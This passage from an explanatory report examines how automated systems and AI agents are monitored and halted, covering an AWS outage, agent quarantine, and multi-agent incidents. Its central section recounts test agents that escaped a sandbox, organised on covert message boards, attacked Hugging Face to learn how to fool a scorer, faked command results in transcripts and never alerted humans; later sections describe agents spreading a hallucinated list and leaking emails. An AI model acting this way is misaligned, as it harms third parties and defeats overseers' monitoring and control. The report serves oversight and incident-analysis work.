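3. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up, deleting plans much older than its own.
4. At about the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
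5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force. All the network addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They traced the problem to DNS by 12.38 a.m. and restored the records by 2.25 a.m.

Each step in this sequence had a sensible purpose. The check was meant to keep old plans out, the clean-up removed clutter, and the three Enactors kept the system running if one location failed. AWS calls the flaw a latent race condition, meaning the result depended on which process finished first. The design error was in how the Enactors shared the records, and it caused a failure only when two were running and one was unusually late, so a test of one Enactor could not have found it.

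### A recovery that stalled

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, failed to recover when DynamoDB came back. Its management system holds a lease on every physical machine, a temporary record that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases slowly expired while the database was down. Existing virtual servers kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

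At 2.25 a.m. the management system began renewing leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". AWS doesn't use the word "metastable" in its summary, but the description fits the definition closely. The database was working again, but the overload continued because the management system kept repeating work it couldn't complete.

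AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers made several other attempts before 4.14 a.m., when they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5.28 a.m., three hours after the DNS repair, the system had leases on all its machines. The engineers had done by hand roughly what a breaker does in its half-open state, when it admits only as much work as a recovering service can finish.

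The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then built up such a large backlog of updates that, from 6.21 a.m., servers were starting without working connections. The delays lasted until 10.36 a.m. Engineers began to relax the limits on requests at 11.23 a.m., and EC2 had fully recovered at 1.50 p.m.

AWS has since said that it will build tests of lease recovery at scale. It also plans to limit the work entering the systems that distribute network settings, based on the length of their queue. The example from Isaacs and colleagues suggests that the limit should help, because their server recovered once its queue was short enough.

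### Health checks that removed working servers

The late network settings also disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. A separate system checks the load balancers and servers and removes any that fail. That morning it was checking new servers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next, so the system repeatedly removed it and put it back.

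All this switching overloaded the health-checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered a larger safeguard, an automatic failover that directs traffic away from an entire location. This left some customers with too little capacity, and connections failed.

AWS's monitors detected the problem at 6.52 a.m. At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy capacity back into service and, according to AWS, resolved the connection errors. Network settings continued to arrive late for another hour, which suggests that removing capacity, a step meant to protect customers, had been causing much of the harm. Engineers left the failover off until 2.09 p.m., accepting that it would not respond to a real failure during that time.

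Another automatic repair went wrong in AWS's data-analysis service, Redshift. When machines in customers' clusters could no longer renew their credentials, Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines. EC2 couldn't supply new ones, so the clusters got stuck partway through the replacement and couldn't answer queries. AWS restored the last of the clusters at 4.05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the outage had officially ended.

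*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes a very similar failure at a large gaming company. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. After some crashed, the rest were so busy that they missed their regular signals to the manager. The manager treated them as dead, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep immediately but woke slowly, so even fewer were left to carry the load, and these missed their signals too. The number of active servers went up and down indefinitely, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

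Either part would have settled down by itself. Busy servers work through their load if they have enough help, and the manager reaches its target if healthy servers answer on time. But each part's attempt to recover disturbed the other. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that cycles like this underlie metastable failures in general, including ones that look like oscillation instead of overload. They designed a new manager that waits until replacement servers are awake before putting any to sleep. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it recovers once the crashes are over and the crashed servers are back. AWS plans a similar limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Both changes keep the safeguard but stop it from removing servers faster than the system can spare them.

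### Limits and quarantine for AI agents

Engineers now apply these methods to AI agents. The retry problem is almost the same, except that the agent's own loop adds another layer of retries. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that reaches its usage limit, then uses up the rest of its user's allowance on retries without finishing any work. The blog recommends limiting each operation to two or three retries across all layers. This limit may be harder to enforce with a language model, which can reword a failed request so that it no longer looks like a retry.

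AWS's *Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends quarantining agents that behave abnormally. The quarantine differs from an ordinary software circuit breaker in almost every way.

| Question | Software circuit breaker | Quarantine for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Failed calls to one service | Call rate, error rate, data access, frequency of decisions and use of resources, chosen to suit each agent |
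| What threshold trips it? | A set number of failures in a set period | A large enough departure from the agent's own baseline |
| Who or what acts? | Code between the two programs | A script that the alarm starts; staff can also start it |
| What does the halt cover? | Calls to that service | Everything the agent does with its credentials |
| How fast does it act? | At once | Within minutes |
| How does activity resume? | Trial calls succeed after a wait | More than one person approves |

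The script first copies the agent's memory, open sessions and unfinished operations, so that investigators can see what it left half done. It then revokes the agent's credentials. AWS warns against merely stopping the program, because it could start again with the same permissions. (Sub-agents with their own credentials would need a separate order.) Finally, the script alerts other workflows that depend on the agent, and these switch to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a member of staff. AWS advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

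The guidance lists resource use among its measures but sets no spending cap. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) includes limits on the cost of each operation in its account of what makes an agent reliable. A spending cap is simple to set and would at least limit the loss from a loop that nobody notices.

The October outage suggests that a limit on automatic quarantines would make sense for agents, like the one AWS plans for its load balancers. If a hundred agents rely on the same tool and it fails, all their error rates will rise together, and an automatic quarantine could shut out all hundred even though none of them is faulty. Staff would then have to approve each agent's return. AWS's guidance for agents doesn't mention such a limit.

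### Wrong answers at a normal rate

Limits on calls and errors do not stop an agent that does the wrong thing at its usual pace without producing an error. A conventional program failed in this way during the outage. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the account information system if that system did not respond. But the system returned invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers until 2.40 a.m.

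The clinic's glove orders would also have passed. The ordering sub-agent places one order a week and every order succeeds, so its call rate and error rate stay flat while the stock of gloves grows. The clinic could track the number of boxes per order, following AWS's advice to choose measures that suit each agent. But AWS also recommends baselines that adjust to normal variation, and growth of ten per cent a week might be gradual enough for such a baseline to rise with it.

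AWS addresses this by also scoring the quality of agents' work. Evaluation software rates whether an agent produced correct output, chose suitable tools and completed the task. A sudden drop in the scores can warn of a problem before the other alarms do. This depends on the evaluator having information that the agent lacks. An evaluator that is given only the forecast and the order would give the clinic's agent a perfect score every week, because the two always match.

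Scoring agents one at a time also misses what they do together. Telukunta and colleagues reviewed 22 tools for managing agents and found that none fully covered these effects. They scored the tools against their own framework, so the exact result depends on their categories.

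## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents that organised unnoticed

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about the same kind of test on 27 June and 5 July. Staff let the test continue after the first alert and paused it for about two days after the second.

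OpenAI gave its account in a technical report in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, described what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the company had detected the agents or responded to them, so OpenAI's own account is the only evidence about the alerts and what staff decided about them.

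### From the first message to the halt

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment, or sandbox. It switched off the filters that normally keep its models from doing such work, to measure their full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

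The agents got out of the sandbox onto the internet, and from there into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The times below are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | – |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board | 14 days |
| 27 June | First security alert; staff let the test continue | 32 days |
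| 5 July | Second alert; OpenAI takes the service that held the board offline | 8 days |
| 7 July | Tests resume | 2 days |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new board | 1 day |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's systems | 2 days 13 hours |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action by the agents that Hugging Face could recover; it cuts off their access that day | 2 days 10 hours |
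| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Third alert at OpenAI | 3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 1 day |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 1 day |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 4 days |

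Hugging Face took about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, to shut out an intruder it couldn't identify. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates the company's security signals from daily noise, and correlating several of those signals exposed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this one took longer. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the material, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. The company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions.

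OpenAI took eight and a half days from the first leak to begin stopping the test, even though the agents were its own. It discovered their connection to the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its intruder had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

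### A board with 1,200 members

The first message came from an agent in training that needed a file it couldn't access to do its task. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a request in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for the service, so they didn't have to break in.

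On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service, which erased the board. Agents started another within a day of the tests resuming. A second board soon replaced it, and Wijk and colleagues found from the stored entries that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages there in the first three hours. By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

They also divided up the work. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents recruited others that were about to run out of time and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. An agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to agree. This evidence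 consists of counts and individual cases, and the investigators did not apply a formal measure of coordination.

The agents also had ways to halt each other. An agent could post HOLD to keep others away from something it was using, or VETO to block a plan. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The process worked less well when an agent announced a risky step and allowed about forty seconds for objections. Nobody objected in time, so the agent went ahead.

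At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process killed the agents, since none had been discussing a shared deadline. Activity on the board then fell sharply. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents about a day and a half later, so an unplanned stop may have done the most to slow the attack.

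### What the agents wanted

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that concluded their task was impossible often started looking for a way to cheat.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They didn't simply hand them in, because they had read the paper that introduced the test and believed that a scoring program would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think this belief was the main reason for the attack. The agents hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and the calculated flags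 would have earned full marks.

A simpler explanation in July was that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's August report also describes them as looking for solutions online, and the transcripts don't rule this out. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60 per cent, and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

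These percentages are less reliable than the message counts. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, so they left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. The size of the group is more certain. The investigators looked for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and the results suggested that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

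OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It chose the dates, could remove any information that wasn't public, and allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access American investigators have after a plane crash.

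### Alerts that stopped nothing

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of these tests focused on the network and the machines. On 27 June, a security tool detected a program scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. Someone at OpenAI therefore understood much of the problem two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

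A week later, the agents' traffic grew so heavy that the package service failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board, or did not understand its importance, and tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

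None of these alerts could stop anything by itself. Each went to a person, who had to decide whether it was serious enough to interrupt a test. Knight Capital's warning emails had the same weakness, but OpenAI's staff did investigate their first alert and correctly identified its source. The weak point was deciding what to do next. An agent behaving badly in a test of hacking ability may have looked like a normal result.

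Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors used by the security tool that had raised the alert. Those credentials might have let an intruder interfere with the monitoring, although OpenAI does not report that the agents did so. An agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the responders began shutting the test down.

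### What a check on one agent could show

A record of one agent's use of the package service would have looked fairly ordinary, at least at first. The agents had permission to use the service, and many shared the same login, so it would have been hard to tell from the records whether one agent or a thousand was writing to it. Counting messages would not necessarily have helped during training either. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

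The agents' reasoning, however, would have shown anyone who read a few transcripts at the time that something was wrong. OpenAI's models write out their working before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. One agent that discovered the board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too.

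The incident is therefore only a partial example of a group failure that no check on a single agent can catch. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it had used them mainly on models doing internal coding work. It says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, although anyone who builds a monitor after an incident knows what to look for.

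A single transcript can't show how many other agents are involved, so a measure of the whole group would have helped. Because OpenAI intended these agents to be isolated, the normal number of messages between them was zero. An alarm set to go off when ten agents had posted to the same place would probably have produced few false alarms, and it would have gone off within three hours of the main board's first message, about two days before the first leak from Hugging Face. But it would have been hard to know where to put the alarm, because nobody had designed the package service as a way for agents to talk, and the agents also used other channels.

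Traffic volume was a cruder signal, but a strong one. By 20 July, the part of the service that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Roughly 1.2 million carried messages or pieces of files, and from a quick inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the rest came from ordinary use. This would have been hard to miss when compared with normal traffic from before May, but a baseline that kept adjusting to recent activity might have hidden it, because the agents had been misusing the service for weeks.

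Some of these agents learned to falsify their records, which is another problem for monitors that rely on those records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, showed false results for commands the agents had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors use a separate record. Either way, a monitor would be safer with a second source of information that the agents can't reach.

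The agents themselves could have raised the alarm, but none did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and kept out of it, but didn't report it.

### What OpenAI halted

The halt of 5 July covered the package service but left the research model unchanged. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board ran on a model that had been in training while the old board existed. Clearing the old board removed the messages, but the model had already had the chance to learn that such a channel was useful.

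Stopping only the agents would not have been enough either. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board the first wave had left behind and adopted its method of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model recovered material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. Because stored material outlasted the agents that left it, a halt had to cover the places where it was stored as well as the agents.

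OpenAI shut things down in stages, starting on 19 July with the ExploitGym runs that were under way. On 20 July it blocked the test from restarting, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and cut off the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. Four days later staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. Although OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, it needed more than a week to be sure that it had stopped everything.

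The halt was a kill switch, with no rule set in advance for ending it. OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each piece of work, under conditions covering the sandbox, network access, prompts, monitoring and human review. Even lower-risk security tests needed clearance before resuming. The report gives no measurable standard for meeting these conditions and no date for bringing back the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted.

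The company also announced new rules for future incidents. They come closer to a circuit breaker, although a person still makes most of the decisions.

| Question | In June and July | Rules announced in August |
|---|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Mainly activity on networks and machines | That, plus agents' reasoning and actions |
| What threshold trips it? | Staff decide that an alert is serious enough | Staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
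| Who or what acts? | Staff on call | Staff on call; OpenAI is building an automatic stop in case they don't answer |
| What does the halt cover? | First the package service, later the test and the model | The activity concerned, which staff will be able to select by workload, agent type or test |
| How fast does it act? | 22 days from the first security alert to stopping the test | A goal of 30 minutes to notify staff, then 30 minutes to decide |
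| How does activity resume? | In early July, after repairs; later, case by case | After approval, under a protocol that will say who can give it |

The most important change is that staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June, they would probably have had to pause the run, because they knew the alert was real. An hour would also have been fast enough in July, when the agents took two and a half days to get from their first new message to Hugging Face's data.

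The number of false alarms will determine whether the rule survives everyday use. OpenAI runs training and tests on a very large scale, and it admits that it often wants agents to find clever shortcuts. The report gives no false-alarm rate for the new monitors. If the monitors page staff several times a night about harmless shortcuts, staff will feel pressure to call alerts false before the half-hour is up.

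### Emergent, or foreseeable?

OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that much of the group's organisation was emergent. Nobody designed the board or its rules, and two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They add that by 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

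But OpenAI had also created conditions in which something like this was likely. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training, the model had earned rewards for getting into parts of its environment it wasn't supposed to use. In tests, agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI allowed them to reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". In preliminary experiments after the incident, running a model with the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its customers could reduce its tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of the previous level.

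The second reading is stronger for anyone deciding when to halt a test. A pattern can be emergent and still predictable from experience, like the gliders in the Game of Life. By 7 July OpenAI had seen its agents build a message board, reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service. That was enough evidence to expect the agents to organise again, though OpenAI could not have known that they would choose Hugging Face or invent a system of vetoes.

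The experiments with customer safeguards are less reassuring than they look because they measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in individual runs. They don't show what a thousand copies would do under the same safeguards if the copies found a place to leave one another notes.

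## AI Village and Moltbook: agents sharing a workspace or a forum

Agents that leave each other notes can also pass on each other's mistakes. AI Village is an experiment that the research initiative AI Digest runs in public. In June 2025, four agents in it spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents share a goal, each has its own memory files and virtual computer, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents.

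### A list of 93 people

The goal that month was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents worked for two hours a day, and visitors could join their chat. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes how they came to look for the list:

1. o3, an OpenAI model, mentioned a mailing list of 93 people. No such list existed.
2. o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.
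3. The agents saved the list to their memory files as a fact.
4. All four searched for it. People in the chat told them repeatedly that it had never existed, but they went on searching.
5. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox. The result contained the agents themselves and the project's help desk.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day log, adds that o3 reported hashes for the missing files. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so a real one would have been good evidence that the file existed. An AI model wrote the log, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies and gives some events in a different order from the other account. But it also quotes Adam, an organiser, who told the agents that they had not lost any sign-up responses. He thought one of them had hallucinated the data and all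 of them had then recorded it. The event still went ahead with 23 people, so the mistake did little more than waste time.

Neither account mentions an automatic monitor. Here is what three kinds of monitor would probably have shown at each step.

| Step | Counting calls and errors | Checking claims against records | Comparing all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mentions the list | An ordinary message | No trace of a list | Nothing unusual |
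| Sonnet creates the file | A successful call | A list of 93 people with no entries | Nothing unusual |
| The agents save the claim | Successful calls | Four notes with a single source | Four agents in agreement |
| All four search | Many searches, few or no errors | Still no list | Four agents on one task, with no result |
| Opus rebuilds the list | A successful call | The wrong addresses | Apparent progress |

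A false belief, here a wrong statement that an agent has stored and acts on, triggers no error. Creating an empty file counts as a success, and so does a search that finds nothing. A monitor that compared the agents might even have rated the third step as positive, because four agents now agreed. It would have needed to trace all four notes back to o3's message to detect the problem.

The mistake was easiest to catch at the second step, when a program could have opened the file and found that it had no entries. This check would be routine if agents had to link any claim about a record to the record itself, although it would cause false alarms whenever an agent mentioned a file that another was still writing. By the fifth step the check was harder, because the file had contents and someone had to judge whether they were the right ones.

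AI Digest could have stopped the agents at any time. Its staff intervened manually when another agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it would stop using its computer. In the case of the list, the accounts mention only attempts to persuade the agents. Halting them might not have helped. They already stopped every day after two hours and resumed the search the next day, presumably because the claim was still in their memory files. Like the clinic's staff, the organisers would have had to correct the stored information before letting the agents resume work.

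A later log from AI Digest describes a failure in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 stopped publishing a numbered series of text fragments and the other agents decided that the silence was intentional. The silence passed 20 hours, about 57 times the previous longest gap. An alarm for overdue output could have detected the failure without interpreting the fragments.

### Loops, real and apparent

People can mistake an ordinary exchange between agents for an endless loop, even though a loop should be easier to spot than a false belief. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who panicked and shut down one of two agents because they seemed to be replying to each other without end. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to make them write more.

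The study ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, tools, messaging channels and a timer. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave. The study was designed to show that certain failures can happen, so it gives no failure rates. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because the timers often failed.

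Many of the failures involved only one agent. An agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret for someone who wasn't its owner, although the email survived on the provider's server. Agents also gave private emails to strangers. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no instruction to stop. Tests of a single agent could have found all of these failures.

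Other failures needed at least two agents. After the false alarm, the researchers tried to produce a real loop. In one attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code to compare with the twin's. Ash worked out what was happening but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

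In another attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words a day between them. At that rate, a spending cap meant for a runaway program would probably not have tripped. A check for repeated text might also have missed the exchange, because the agents had moved on to designing a protocol for coordinating their work. A time limit that a person had to renew would have worked better.

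Agreement between agents caused a different failure. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, and one praised the other for also catching it. But both had checked the story by asking the Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

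The same channels also carried useful warnings. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file and later learned that Mira had accepted a similar one. Doug told Mira that the request looked like a manipulation attempt, and Mira agreed to be more careful. In another case, though, one agent shared a set of rules that an outsider could edit, and it did so without being asked by the agent that received them or by anyone else. Halting all messages between agents would have stopped the warning as well as the rules.

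Owners could stop their agents, but in the one clear case of a long loop, the owner took more than a week to intervene. Flux had also scheduled a background job to keep checking for Ash's messages, so stopping the conversation would have left that job running. The agents could not reliably stop themselves either. In a dispute with a researcher, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it could not block new messages and answered whenever somebody else wrote to it.

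### Moltbook's missing population

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, let agents from anywhere post in one public forum. ETV Bharat's *Moltbook* (2026) credits the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht with developing it. Like Reddit, it has communities, comments and votes, but only agents are supposed to post. Most of them run on OpenClaw. Its timer, called a heartbeat, prompts an agent at intervals to check whether anything needs doing.

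Estimates of Moltbook's size vary widely. Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, counted growth from 149 to 27,269 agents in nine days. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a homepage claiming more than 2.8 million agents, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found about 185,000 active agents. Security researchers at the company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 each. Nothing stopped owners from using a simple program to register more.

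Agents on the forum appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and to propose a new language. Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* reported that one posted a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity. The security flaw had allowed people to post as any agent, and even without it an owner could tell an agent what to write. Yet many observers took posts like these as emergent behaviour, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) described a forum with no human users in the interaction loop.

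### Looking for people in the timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from those under human influence. An agent that posts when its heartbeat wakes it should do so at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average but a value well above 1. Li treated accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as under human influence.

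Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which was enough to classify them. Of these, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent fell in between. Li then looked for the first account to post each of six patterns that had attracted attention.

| Pattern | First account's timing | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | Probably human |
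| Crustafarianism | Irregular | Probably human |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | Probably human |
| Manifestos against humans | In between | Probably human, because such posts became about seven times rarer after a shutdown |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | Moltbook's own instructions suggested it |
| A secret language | Not classified | Unclear |

None of the six came from a clearly regular account. This is good reason to doubt the original headlines, but Li's wording is more confident than the evidence supports. Li had no posts of known origin, and the timing classes were almost unrelated to signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language.

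The main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown from 1 to 3 February. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, which Li takes as confirmation that people were operating them. But Li also attributes a high share of accounts with regular timing from 3 to 6 February to their having resumed before the human operators did, which conflicts with the first explanation. Every agent needed a person to log it in again, so the order of return may mostly reflect which owners were paying attention. The drop in manifestos could likewise be due only to the novelty wearing off.

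*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but disputes the reverse. An autonomous agent may post at odd times because another agent has mentioned it, because a failed request has to run again, or because somebody has closed a laptop. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses several signs together, on 10,659 pairs of agents and their owners. It flags an agent as possibly human-controlled if it meets at least three of these conditions:

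- It makes fewer than a tenth of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. on the American east coast.
- It is silent for more than 12 hours at a stretch.
- Its hourly activity is among the most uneven tenth of the sample.
- It makes more than nine-tenths of its posts at weekends.

This test should wrongly flag fewer agents than a single measure would. It could still miss a person in Tokyo who posts on weekday afternoons, because those hours are night in New York and the person could meet at most two of the conditions.

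It may be impossible to tell whether an agent wrote a single post by itself or on its owner's instruction. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that, for any post an agent might write by itself, a private instruction from its owner could have produced exactly the same text at the same time, unless the post replies to an event faster than a person could have typed the instruction. In other cases, observers can only look for evidence in timing and in patterns across many agents.

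Even a perfect timing test would show only who triggered a post, not whose idea it was. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an agent in its own experiment whose file included instructions to start conversations, take positions and act without waiting for human input. Such an agent would look independent at every heartbeat because its owner had instructed it to act that way.

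Patterns in agents' replies to one another are better candidates for emergence, since no single owner writes both sides. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that hostile early posts in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies. However, Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second returned the comment only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may only superficially resemble social life. Laboratory populations, where researchers write every instruction, are better suited to determining whether such patterns are emergent.

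### One operator in the baseline

Knowing what caused a harmful pattern matters more when ending a halt than when starting one. A pause can interrupt a flood of harmful posts whether agents or people are behind it, just as the pause in E-mini trading worked before anyone knew the cause. But banning accounts may be enough if one person is behind the posts, while a pattern that arises between agents may return until someone changes how they interact.

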